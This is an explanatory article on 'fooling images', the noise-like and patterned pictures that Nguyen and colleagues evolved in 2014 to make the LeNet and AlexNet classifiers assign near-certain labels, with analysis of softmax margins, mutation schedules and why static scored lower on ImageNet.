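# Noise-like images evolved pixel by pixel to fool image classifiers

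## Image classifiers, confidence scores and evolutionary search

A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, assigns to a category with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* for images they had generated with a computer process modelled on Darwinian evolution. Some of these images look like television static, but the classifiers labelled them as handwritten digits or everyday objects with over 99% confidence.

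### From pixels to a confidence

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes three numbers per pixel, or 196,608 in all. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, usually called pixel space. Two images are close together in this space if their pixel values are nearly the same.

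A classifier is a function on that space: a list of pixel values goes in, and one of k labels comes out. The classifiers in these experiments are deep neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in those layers (the weights) by nudging them, over many example images, until the output tends to agree with the labels that people gave the examples. The last layer produces one score per class, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, state it in the standard form, where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes j:

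P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(j))

P(c) is the classifier's confidence in class c. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for car. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives confidences of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 100 to all three scores would change nothing, because the common factor cancels. Only the differences count. Dividing the formula through by the target class's exponential makes this explicit, with t for the target and the sum now running over the other classes:

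P(t) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−[S(t) − S(j)]))

The quantity in square brackets is the margin, the target class's score minus a rival class's score. If all the rivals have the same score, a ten-class network reaches 99% confidence at a margin of about 6.8, and a thousand-class network reaches it at about 11.5. For 99.99% confidence, the margins are about 11.4 and 16.1.

A search can raise a classifier's confidence in "fox" by raising the score for fox or just by lowering the scores for everything else. Simonyan and colleagues noticed this when they were generating pictures to show what a network had learned about a class. They therefore maximised the raw class score. When they tried maximising the confidence instead, the pictures were less informative.

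The confidences always add up to 1 over the classes in the training set. A digit classifier given a photograph of a teapot must divide all the probability among the ten digits, because it has no "none of these" option. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, blame fooling images on this closed list, since it forces the network to pick a known class for any input. This can only be part of the explanation, because the closed list guarantees that some class ranks first (barring a tie) but not that it gets 99%. When the scores are equal, softmax gives each of the ten digits 0.1, which would be a workable way to indicate that the input is unfamiliar.

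### Two datasets and two networks

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training. Nguyen and colleagues used it with LeNet, an early convolutional network. The first layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across the whole image, so they detect a stroke wherever it appears. The researchers' copy of LeNet, which came with the software package Caffe, had an error rate of 0.94%.

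ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The 2012 competition version has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as Japanese spaniel and Blenheim spaniel. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, is a larger convolutional network for classifying these photographs. The Caffe version that Nguyen and colleagues used got its first choice wrong 42.6% of the time, close to the original's 40.7% and far below the 99.9% expected from random guessing.

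### The small region that real images occupy

Nearly all possible images contain nothing a person would call a picture. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size, and choosing the pixel values at random produces static practically every time.

The pixels in real images, by contrast, are related to one another. A well-known test set consists of 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels and therefore a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The pictures differ only in the camera's position, which has two degrees of freedom, and the lighting, which has one. The 698 points should therefore lie on or near a curved three-dimensional sheet, called a manifold, within the larger space. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) puts the dimension of the corresponding manifold for MNIST's images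 of the digit 1 at between 8 and 11, although each image has 784 pixels. This estimate is uncertain. Five of the eight estimation methods compared gave values between 7.9 and 10, but one gave 84.7.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) acknowledges that it is somewhat controversial whether natural photographs in general lie near a low-dimensional manifold. The paper cites two reasons to think they do, at least roughly. Slightly changing the contrast or brightness of a natural image produces another natural image, and randomly drawn pixels hardly ever form a meaningful image. An image is off-manifold if it lies far from the small part of pixel space that natural images or handwritten digits occupy. Static is off-manifold whatever the manifold's exact dimension, but the softmax formula still returns class probabilities for it.

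### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm improves a collection of candidate solutions, called the population, by trial and error. Mouret and Clune (2015) set out the vocabulary, which comes from biology, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Each candidate has a genome, which is the description the algorithm can alter, and a fitness, which is a number that measures how good the candidate is. Mutation changes a genome at random. Selection determines which candidates reproduce, usually favouring the fitter ones. In the fooling experiments, the candidates are images, and an image's fitness is the classifier's confidence in the target class.

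In its simplest form, the algorithm copies an image, mutates the copy, and runs the copy through the classifier, which counts as one query. If the confidence in the target class has risen, the copy replaces the original. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy and tries again. This is hill climbing, because there is only one current image. A full evolutionary algorithm does much the same with many images at once. Mutation alone would turn static into more static, so progress comes from keeping the occasional helpful change and building on it.

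An evolutionary search treats the classifier as a black box, using its confidence scores without needing access to its weights. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though much better images exist. Nguyen and colleagues thought this might happen in their experiments and prevent evolution from ever reaching high confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues used a variant called MAP-Elites, which searches for all classes at once. It keeps an archive of the best image found so far for each class, so the archive for ImageNet has 1,000 places. At each step, the algorithm picks a random image from the archive, mutates it and runs the classifier on it once to get a confidence score for every class. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher. An image that was long the best "lizard" can therefore become the ancestor of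 the best "toy dog". Mouret and Clune report that this shared search finds better images than separate searches do. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because it saves computation, and they say that evolving images for one class at a time did not alter their results.

### Direct and indirect encoding

The encoding is the rule that turns a genome into an image, and it governs what a mutation can do.

Under a direct encoding, the genome is the list of pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues used one integer per pixel for MNIST and three per pixel for ImageNet (hue, saturation and brightness), each starting at a random value between 0 and 255. Each number mutated independently, so one pixel could go from 130 to 141 while the pixel beside it stayed the same or shifted by an unrelated amount. Each number initially had a 10% chance of changing, so one mutation of a digit image changed about 78 of its 784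 pixels. This rate halved every 1,000 generations. The encoding can represent any photograph, but nothing in the mutation process makes lines, edges or uniform patches of grey more likely, so the images it produces look like static.

In an indirect encoding, one element of the genome can affect many parts of the image. These experiments use a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour. The computer draws the picture by running the network once for every pixel. Evolution changes the network's weights, its connections, and the functions at its nodes, such as sines and bell curves. If the network computes brightness as the sine of 3y, where y is the height in the image, the picture consists of horizontal bands. A single mutation that changes the 3 to a 6 gives almost every pixel a new value and doubles the number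 of bands, which remain as regular as before. A bell curve applied to x makes the left half mirror the right.

CPPNs can also produce images that people recognise. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolve images by choosing the ones they like, and they have named some of the results after objects. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these through a network trained on ImageNet, its top prediction often fitted the breeder's name. So if evolution with CPPNs produces unrecognisable images, it is not because the encoding is unable to produce recognisable ones, although there is no similar evidence for the direct encoding.

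### What researchers knew by late 2014

The question of which inputs make a network produce a given output is nearly as old as back-propagation, the standard method of training networks. Back-propagation carries the output error backwards through the layers to correct the weights. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, kept the weights fixed and carried the error back to the input, correcting that instead. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the idea for continuous multilayer networks in general and pointed out that the answer is not unique, since different starting points lead to different inputs.

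Kindermann and Linden then applied inversion to handwritten digits. According to Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, their 1990 article showed that networks which classified unseen digits well often struggled to reject counterexamples such as random patterns. The core of the phenomenon was therefore documented 24 years before the term "fooling image" appeared. Linden (1992) described the obvious remedy in a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, which was to generate counterexamples by inversion, have a person label them and add them to the training set. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, also addressed the rejection problem through training. A student thesis from the Swedish university college in Skövde, *The Effects of Using Results from Inversion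 by Evolutionary Algorithms* (2000), replaced the gradient with an evolutionary algorithm and retrained a digit network on the patterns the algorithm found.

With deeper networks came a different motive, which was to see what a network had learned. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, looked for the input that maximises the activation of one internal unit:

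x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and the condition fixes the overall magnitude of the pixel vector, so the search cannot raise h just by making every pixel more extreme. They began with 28 by 28 images of uniform random pixels and changed all the pixels at once in the direction that raised h fastest. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns tended to resemble parts of images. However, these were hidden units in networks trained without labels, so there was no class confidence to raise.

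Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of a network trained on ImageNet. Starting from a blank image, they maximised S(c) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values in the image I. The resulting images contained features such as dog faces and fox ears. Their paper gives no confidence values for these images, but Nguyen and colleagues later obtained them by repeating the procedure.

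Meanwhile Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found a failure much closer to home. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that would move it to a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

For AlexNet, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on that scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to see, and the network classified all the printed examples as "ostrich". Random noise has a far weaker effect. On one small MNIST network, an optimised change averaging 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

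A perturbed photograph of this kind starts on the manifold and barely moves. A person still sees the lion, but the network no longer classifies it correctly. A fooling image of the static kind starts far from any real picture in pixel space and stays far away. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, consider fooling images the more severe failure in some respects, since such an image rarely contains anything relevant to the class at any stage of its making. Static also has no correct label because it doesn't depict any of the classes, even poorly, so the only reasonable response from a classifier without a "none of these" option is low confidence in every class.

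## The MNIST experiment of December 2014

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognisable images and did not set out to fool the networks. The pictures from Picbreeder made this hope seem realistic for CPPNs. They thought the search could also end with low confidence in every class. If it did not get stuck at local optima, it could instead reach high confidence with almost the same image for every class, since Szegedy and colleagues had recently shown that an imperceptible change can switch a network's label.

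The main target was AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues added LeNet to check that their results held for another network and dataset, but they report the MNIST runs first, and these are the simplest illustration of the method. They used the Caffe version of LeNet, which was slightly less accurate than the original LeNet-5, whose error rate was 0.8%. It also used a different activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. The original used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every input into a fixed range, while the Caffe version sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

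### The algorithm

With the direct encoding, a run on MNIST goes as follows:

1. Create a starting population of random static, with grey values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and store the best image for each digit as that digit's champion.
2. Copy a random champion and select each of the copy's pixels for mutation with probability 0.1.
3. Change each selected value by a random amount, using an operator called polynomial mutation.
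4. Run LeNet on the resulting child, which replaces the champion of any digit for which it scores higher.
5. Return to step 2.

A generation is one batch of children. On average, 78 pixels are selected in each child, and the number is usually between 62 and 95. The MNIST runs lasted only 200 generations, according to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, so the mutation rate was never halved.

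A child can succeed in a different class from its parent. Suppose the champions for 3 and 8 have confidences of 0.45 and 0.30, and a child of the champion for 3 scores 0.40 for 3 and 0.35 for 8. The child is a worse "3" than its parent, but it becomes the new champion for 8. Early in a run, one image can be the champion for several digits at once. But an image's ten confidences add up to 1, so only one of them can exceed 0.5, and the archive must contain ten different images by the time every champion is above 99%.

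### The size of a mutation

Polynomial mutation, which Deb and Agrawal proposed, makes small changes common and large ones rare. For each selected pixel, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a step δ, expressed as a fraction of the full range of values. The Python library pygenalgo uses the operator's basic form:

δ = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1, if u ≤ 0.5

δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(η+1)), if u > 0.5

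The new grey value is the old one plus 255δ, rounded to a whole number. The pixel gets darker if u is below 0.5 and lighter if u is above it. The distribution index, η (eta), controls how tightly the steps cluster around zero.

Nguyen and colleagues report a fixed "mutation strength" of 15 without defining the term. It is probably η, the only adjustable number in the formula. If so, "strength" is a confusing name, because a larger η makes the steps smaller, according to the documentation of Optuna, another optimisation library. A value of 15 would be fairly ordinary. According to a passage quoted in Prado's *SBX and Polynomial Mutation* (2020), Deb and Agrawal found values from 20 to 100 adequate for most of the problems they tried.

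When a pixel has a grey value of 130 and η is 15, a u of 0.3 makes δ the sixteenth root of 0.6, minus 1, or about −0.031, and the pixel darkens to 122. If u is 0.9, δ is about 0.096 and the pixel lightens to 154.

The average step size follows from the formula. When u is below 0.5, 2u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of its (η+1)th root is (η+1)/(η+2). The average step is 1 minus this, or 1/(η+2), and by symmetry the same holds when u is above 0.5. For η = 15, the average step is 1/17 of the range, or 15 grey levels. Reading "strength 15" as a typical step of 15 grey levels happens to give the same figure, so the ambiguity makes little practical difference. Half of the steps are smaller than 11 grey levels, one in ten is larger than 34, and one in a hundred is larger than 64.

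These figures do not account for the ends of the scale, where a step could take a pixel below 0 or above 255. Optuna's version of the operator compresses steps near a limit so that they never cross it. The correction is negligible for a pixel in the middle of the range.

Each mutation changes the image modestly. Over all 784 pixels, a child differs from its parent by about 6.5 grey levels (root mean square), while two unrelated images of random static differ by about 104. A child replaces the champion if its 78 or so pixel changes together raise the classifier's confidence, even if some of them lower it. Many neutral or slightly harmful changes therefore survive alongside the useful ones.

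### The number of queries

Nguyen and colleagues do not state how many children each generation of the MNIST runs contained. Gupta and colleagues give a population size of 400 for the original ImageNet runs. For MNIST, they say only that the original method needed about eight times as many queries as their own later method, which used 500 per digit. This implies about 4,000 queries per digit, or 40,000 for all ten digits. Over 200 generations, that would be roughly 200 children per generation, but "about eightfold" is too imprecise to confirm this number.

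On this estimate, the first 50 generations took around 10,000 queries in total, or 1,000 per digit. That total is about a sixth of the number of images in LeNet's training set. *Fooling Code*, the guide to the program that Nguyen and colleagues released, gives a running time of about five minutes or less for 200 generations on an ordinary four-core machine.

### Static at 99.99% confidence

In fewer than 50 generations, evolution produced unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99%. It is slightly unclear how these two results fit together, because if every run had reached 99.99% for every digit before generation 50, the median would have reached it by then too. A cautious reading is that evolution could reach this level quickly for any digit, and that at least half of the champions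 had reached it by generation 200.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in multiple independent runs, each starting from its own random images, and kept getting the same outcome, so the result did not depend on a lucky start. They do not report how many runs used the direct encoding, but they selected the runs for the printed examples at random, so the examples are unlikely to be just the most striking cases.

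When LeNet assigns 99.99% confidence to one digit, the other nine share the remaining 0.01%. As an accuracy rate, 99.99% would mean one error in 10,000 images. That would be a very strong claim even for real digits, since LeNet misclassifies 94 of every 10,000.

The images are squares of grey static, with dark, light and intermediate pixels in no apparent order. They have neither the pale, connected stroke nor the plain black background of a real MNIST digit. Nguyen and colleagues write that the images "look nothing like the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset". This was their own judgement, as they report no experiment in which other people tried to name the digits. It is hard to dispute for the static, but people might still do better than chance if they had to guess.

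The mutation process explains why the static never clears. Assuming each batch of children comes from the previous generation's champions, a line of descent gains at most one mutation per generation. After 50 generations, the average pixel has changed at most five times. If the steps went in random directions, five of them would typically move a pixel by about 46 grey levels, less than the spread of the original random values (about 74), so most of the starting noise would remain. Selection pushes some pixels consistently in one direction, but only if they affect the confidence. A pixel that makes no difference to LeNet stays random however long the run, because the fitness function does not reward a plain background or a continuous line.

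The CPPN runs reached the same confidence of 99.99% after only a few generations, and their median was at that level by generation 200. Their images were also unrecognisable, but they had strokes and other regular features. Some of these recurred across 50 independent runs, such as vertical bars in images that LeNet classified as 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half of those it classified as 2. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evolution was exploiting features that LeNet had learned to associate with particular digits. The static from the direct runs has no comparable features visible to the eye, so it gives much less of a clue to what LeNet was responding to.

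### What the result ruled out

On MNIST, a simple search found images for every digit that the classifier labeled with near-certainty. The local optima that had been feared may well exist, but they did not prevent this result.

The result also shows that LeNet does not reliably give unfamiliar images low confidence. High-confidence static exists for every digit, and evolution finds it easily. The evolved images may not be typical of static, however, because they are the best of thousands, each descended from earlier winners. A network could give low confidence to nearly all random images and still have enough high-confidence ones within reach of the search. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the confidences of the random images at the start of the runs, so their results are little evidence of how LeNet treats static that has not been optimised.

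Neither encoding produced the hoped-for recognisable images. A CPPN can draw recognisable pictures, so its failure on MNIST suggests that LeNet's confidence is a poor guide to what people recognise. The direct encoding's mutations do not favour lines or plain areas, so static was the expected result if the search found anything at all, but LeNet's confidence in it was surprising. A longer run would be unlikely to help, because it would keep selecting for a larger margin, and the experiment had already shown that the margin can become very large without the image resembling a digit.

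The remaining possibility was that nearly the same image would serve for every class. Nguyen and colleagues reject it because evolution produced such diverse images, but the images they cite come from the ImageNet experiments. This possibility is harder to rule out for static on MNIST. The ten champions in a finished archive must be different images, but they can share recent ancestors, and the paper does not report how far apart they are in pixel space. The static images for 3 and 7 could be close relatives that differ by a few hundred small steps.

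The images might also exploit quirks of one particular network. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 300 CPPN images on each, and tested them on the other. On average, the second network gave 46% of the images the same label as the first, compared with about 10% expected if the labels were unrelated. For 27% of the images, the two networks agreed and were both at least 99% confident. So a substantial share of these images exploit something that separately trained networks have in common, while many others work only on the network used to evolve them. The test included only CPPN images. Static might transfer less well because it has no bars or strokes that a second network could detect.

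The static result on MNIST has limited independent confirmation. Gupta and colleagues repeat the 99.99% figure for both encodings, but they cite the original paper for it and do not make clear whether they reran those searches. They reached 99.68% on LeNet with a different pixel-by-pixel method of their own, which supports the same conclusion.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet might be easy to fool because MNIST is small. With only 60,000 training images, a network may overfit, meaning that it learns peculiarities of those images instead of the general shapes of the digits. LeNet's low error rate on test digits it had not trained on counts against overfitting in the usual sense. But the test digits come from the same collection as the training images and occupy the same small region of pixel space, so LeNet's accuracy on them is no evidence of how it classifies images elsewhere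 in that space. To test whether a larger and more varied training set would constrain a network better, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network trained on 1.3 million photographs.

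## The ImageNet experiment of December 2014

Nguyen and colleagues evolved noise-like images for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes to test whether its larger training set made it harder to fool than LeNet. For most classes, the search reached far lower confidence than it had on MNIST, but for a few dozen it still reached 99%.

### Changes to the setup

The genome held values for hue, saturation and brightness at each of 256 by 256 pixels, so it was about 250 times as long as the genome for a digit image. The search again started from random static and used the same mutation operator. There were five runs, each lasting 20,000 generations instead of 200.

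Nguyen and colleagues also changed how they calculated fitness. They cut five crops of 227 by 227 pixels from every image, one from the centre and one from each corner, and added the mirror image of each. An image's fitness for a class was AlexNet's average confidence over these ten crops. An image that averages 99% must therefore score at least 90% on every crop. A low average is harder to interpret, because 20% could mean 20% on every crop, or nearly 100% on two crops and almost 0% on the other eight.

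Gupta and colleagues give a population of 400 for these runs. At that size, one run tested 8 million images, or 8,000 per class. That is only about twice the estimated 4,000 per digit on MNIST, although the genome is 250 times as long. For each class, the search tested one image for every 25 numbers in the genome, compared with about five images for every number on MNIST.

Computing power probably limited the number of generations. According to *Fooling Code*, 5,000 generations on ImageNet took about four days on 128 processor cores, so 20,000 would take about 16 days at that speed. That figure is for CPPN images, and static was probably quicker because it doesn't require running a CPPN to draw each picture.

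### High confidence for 45 classes

After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, over 200 times the 0.1% that each class would get if AlexNet divided its confidence equally. The search had made progress, but at 21.59% AlexNet could still rank another class above the target.

For 45 of the 1,000 classes, evolution found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. It is unclear whether a class counted if only one of the five runs produced such an image. If so, 45 is more than a single run would be expected to achieve. Zhou and Firestone (2018) reproduce the examples labeled armadillo, bubble, centipede, jackfruit and robin. Nguyen and colleagues thought that someone who already knew the label might make out some features of the class in a few of the images, but that nobody would name the class unprompted.

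With the search budget used in 2014, static fooled LeNet on every digit but reached 99% confidence with AlexNet on only 4.5% of the ImageNet classes. The original abstract makes this result easy to overstate. It describes finding high-confidence images for "each dataset class" on either dataset, and its example is a network "labeling with certainty that white noise static is a lion". Both statements are defensible if the methods are taken together. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) describes the static and the CPPN patterns on MNIST and then adds that "the same property also appears" with ImageNet, so a reader could easily conclude that static fooled AlexNet as thoroughly as LeNet.

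### Comparison with CPPN images and photographs

CPPN images fooled the same network much more effectively, reaching a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the static images had. In five independent runs, evolution found high-confidence images for most classes, many of them above 99.99%. The difference between the two encodings was statistically significant (p < 0.0001 on a rank-based test).

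Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which the network had not trained on. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the confidences:

| Images | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| CPPN images, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Photographs that AlexNet classified correctly | 86.7% |
| All validation photographs | 60.3% |
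| Photographs that AlexNet misclassified | 33.7% |
| Static, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |

The figure for photographs appears to be AlexNet's confidence in its first choice, right or wrong, while the figure for evolved images is its confidence in the target class, so the two are not exactly comparable. Even so, AlexNet's confidence differed widely between the two kinds of fooling image. It was about as confident in a typical CPPN image as in a photograph it classified correctly, but less confident in typical static than in a photograph it got wrong.

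The simplest defence is to reject any image whose confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold of 60% would reject the static for most target classes, but it would also reject about half of all real photographs. It would let most of the CPPN images through, and the static for the 45 successful classes would pass almost any threshold.

### How the search slowed down

Each run lasted 20,000 generations. The mutation rate began at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations, 19 times in all, so little changed in the later part of the run.

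The figures below are calculated from the published settings, not measured from the runs. They assume that the program applied the halving rule exactly as described, with no minimum rate.

| Generations | Expected number of changes per child | Children identical to their parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–999 | 19,661 | almost none |
| 5,000–5,999 | 614 | almost none |
| 10,000–10,999 | 19 | almost none |
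| 14,000–14,999 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 17,000–17,999 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 19,000–19,999 | 0.04 | 96% |

An early child differed from its parent in about 19,660 of its 196,608 numbers, spread over roughly 27% of the pixels. By generation 14,000, the average child differed in about one number. In the last thousand generations, the average was 0.04, so about 24 of every 25 children were exact copies of images that AlexNet had already scored. Testing an exact copy wastes a query because it cannot score higher than its parent.

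Reducing the mutation rate during a search makes sense because a large mutation mixes helpful and harmful changes, and once an image is already good, the harmful ones tend to outweigh the helpful ones. Smaller mutations allow finer adjustments, but a child with very few changes can hardly affect the confidence. If the effects of separate changes on the margin are roughly independent, their combined size typically grows with the square root of their number, so a child with 1.2 changes would move the margin only 1/128 as far as a child with 19,660.

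About half of all the changes the search tried came in the first 1,000 generations, which used only about 400 of the 8,000 queries for each class. The last 6,000 generations used 30% of the queries, but the search tried fewer than 1,000 changes to single numbers per class in them, too few to cover even 1% of the numbers in one image.

A longer run under the same rule would therefore have been nearly useless, because each class could expect only about 15 more changes after generation 20,000, however long the search continued. This makes the failure of most classes "even after 20,000 generations", as Nguyen and colleagues put it, weaker evidence of AlexNet's resistance than it seems. The images may have stopped improving well before mutations became rare, in which case the schedule did little harm, but the final confidence alone can't show whether they had.

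### Why static scored lower than on MNIST

The move from MNIST to ImageNet changed the network, the training data, the number of classes, the size of the images, the fitness and the number of queries per pixel. No experiment from 2014 varied these one at a time, so any explanation for the lower score relies on indirect evidence.

Part of the difference comes from the number of classes, because a target class has 999 rivals on AlexNet and only nine on LeNet. If all the rivals have equal scores, a confidence of 21.59% on AlexNet means the target's score exceeds each rival's by about 5.6. The same margin on a ten-class network would give 97%. The number of classes doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because LeNet's 99.99% corresponds to a margin of 11.4, which would still give 98.9% with 1,000 classes. The typical static image for AlexNet therefore achieved about half the margin of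 the static for LeNet, but this comparison is only approximate because the two networks' scores are not on a common scale.

In practice, the competing classes do not all have equal scores, and similar classes make high confidence hardest to reach. If a pattern raises the scores for Japanese spaniel and Blenheim spaniel equally, neither can get more than 50%, however far both are above the other 998 classes. With two such competing classes, the limit falls to a third. To reach 99% against even one competing class, the target's score must be 4.6 higher.

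Nguyen and colleagues discuss this kind of competition only for CPPN images. In those runs, confidence was unusually low for a band of 130 neighbouring classes, the dogs and cats, of which ImageNet has many varieties. The researchers suggest that evolution had trouble finding an image that scored high for one breed and low for related breeds. They do not say whether the noise-like images had the same weak band. It would be natural if they did, but dogs and cats alone could not explain the low median. At least half of the classes were at or below 21.59%, so even if all 130 dog and cat classes were among them, about 370 others were too.

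Better evidence for competition between similar classes comes from a later experiment with the same 1,000 classes. Lehman, Risi and Clune (2016), in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, used MAP-Elites to evolve three-dimensional objects with CPPNs and scored pictures of them with another ImageNet network. Evolution often stalled on very specific classes, such as a single breed of dog, and on complicated scenes, such as a grocery store. Results improved when they added broader classes such as "dog" to the archive, scoring each by the sum of its members' confidences, so that an image could score well as a dog before it scored well as a particular breed. Their objects looked nothing like static, but the competition comes from the classifier's output, so it should affect any encoding.

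Nguyen and colleagues' original hypothesis, overfitting, has less support. They offer it as another possible reason why the CPPN runs did poorly on dogs and cats. AlexNet had trained on many more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, so it might have overfitted less to them and been harder to fool. If so, larger datasets would help. However, AlexNet had trained on 1.3 million photographs, and CPPN images still reached a median confidence of 88.11%. ImageNet is also larger than MNIST mainly because it has more classes. It has about 1,300 training images per class, while MNIST has about 6,000 per digit, so it is doubtful that AlexNet had learned any one class more thoroughly than LeNet had.

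Another of their experiments suggests that AlexNet was not simply robust to unrecognisable images made of freely varying pixels. They repeated the procedure of Simonyan and colleagues, which uses the network's weights to adjust all the pixels at once, but maximised the confidence instead of the raw score. Starting near the average of the ImageNet images, they reached 99.99% for the 20 example classes they show, with mostly unrecognisable results. These images do not look like the evolved static, but the direct encoding can represent them. For those classes at least, high-confidence images existed, and the difficulty was finding them by random mutation.

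Averaging over ten crops probably made this harder. The corner crops begin up to 29 pixels apart, so the same pixel appears in different places in different crops, and on the opposite side in the mirrored ones. A convolutional network tolerates some shifting, and the bands and repeated motifs of a CPPN image often look much the same after a shift, but static has no large shapes that do. About 60% of the pixels appear in all ten crops, and changing any of them could help in one crop and hurt in another.

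Nobody has measured how much the averaging hindered the search. In a related test in the supplementary material, the fitness was the average confidence of three different networks, and the median was still 65.2% after 4,000 generations, although the encoding that produced the images is not stated. Gupta and colleagues repeated the static search on AlexNet with the same number of queries and reached a median of 25.89%. They do not mention averaging over crops. If they used a single view of each image, their similar score suggests that the averaging was not the main obstacle.

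All 1,000 classes shared a budget of 8 million queries. Sharing may not have mattered much, since Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for one class at a time gave the same results, though they do not show the data. It probably hindered the search most late in a run, when each class's best image had become specialised and a mutated copy of the robin image, for example, was unlikely to beat the best jackfruit image.

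MAP-Elites also picks its parents at random, so it uses as many queries on stalled classes as on those still improving. Lehman and colleagues instead made a class less likely to supply a parent each time its offspring failed to replace any champion. In ten short runs of 70,000 queries each, this helped more than adding the broader classes did.

The budget of 8,000 queries per class was small for static, which evolution had to improve through independent changes to 196,608 numbers, although CPPN images succeeded with only 2,000. The falling mutation rate also left much of the budget for static unused. The limited budget is the explanation with the most direct support, since Gupta and colleagues later used a larger one to raise the median for static on AlexNet above 99%.

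## Why random pixel changes reach high confidence

A larger search budget can bring static to 99% confidence only if high-confidence images exist far from any real picture and small random changes lead towards them.

### Regions with almost no real images

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that random pixel changes can reach high confidence because LeNet and AlexNet are discriminative models, which learn p(y|X), the probability of each label y given an image X. Training sets boundaries between classes that divide all of pixel space, including the parts with no training images. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a class's region can be far larger than the part its real images occupy, so an image deep inside the region may get high confidence without resembling the class.

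A classifier with a single input shows the same effect. Suppose it tells mice from rats by weight. The mice in its training data weigh about 20 grams and the rats about 300, and it learns a margin of (weight − 160)/20 in favour of "rat". A 300-gram rat has a margin of 7, which gives 99.9% confidence. A five-tonne elephant has a margin of about 250,000, so the classifier labels it a rat with higher confidence than it gives any real rat. Training didn't prevent this because the data contained no animals of that weight.

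Later measurements support the premise that real images fill very little of a class's region. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) added rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies to a set of vegetable-seed photographs, then drew the smallest possible box around each class. At 32 by 32 pixels, their average figure corresponds to a box filling about 10^−1067 of pixel space. A classifier must divide all of that space among the 15 classes, so each class's region fills a fifteenth of it on average.

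Machine-learning methods assume that the learned function varies only along the manifold or between manifolds (Serban, Poll and Visser, *Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it corrects the network's output only at the training images.

A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X), which also yields p(X), the probability of encountering the input. The elephant's weight would have a tiny p(X), and the classifier could lower its confidence accordingly. Nguyen and colleagues thought that generative models might therefore be harder to fool, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) follows the same reasoning. To counter noise-like images that get high confidence, which it calls "distal adversarials", it proposes a classifier built on generative models of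 the digits.

Two findings complicate this argument. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a generative model with an error rate of 0.88% on MNIST. When they altered the digits by up to 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 97.5%. A generative model can thus still make errors on altered digits, though the test did not include static. The model's estimate of p(X) can also be wrong. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite reports of generative models that gave high probability to inputs unlike their training data.

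The discriminative account explains why static gets a label, but not why the confidence in that label is high. Something else must make confidence increase as images get farther from the training data.

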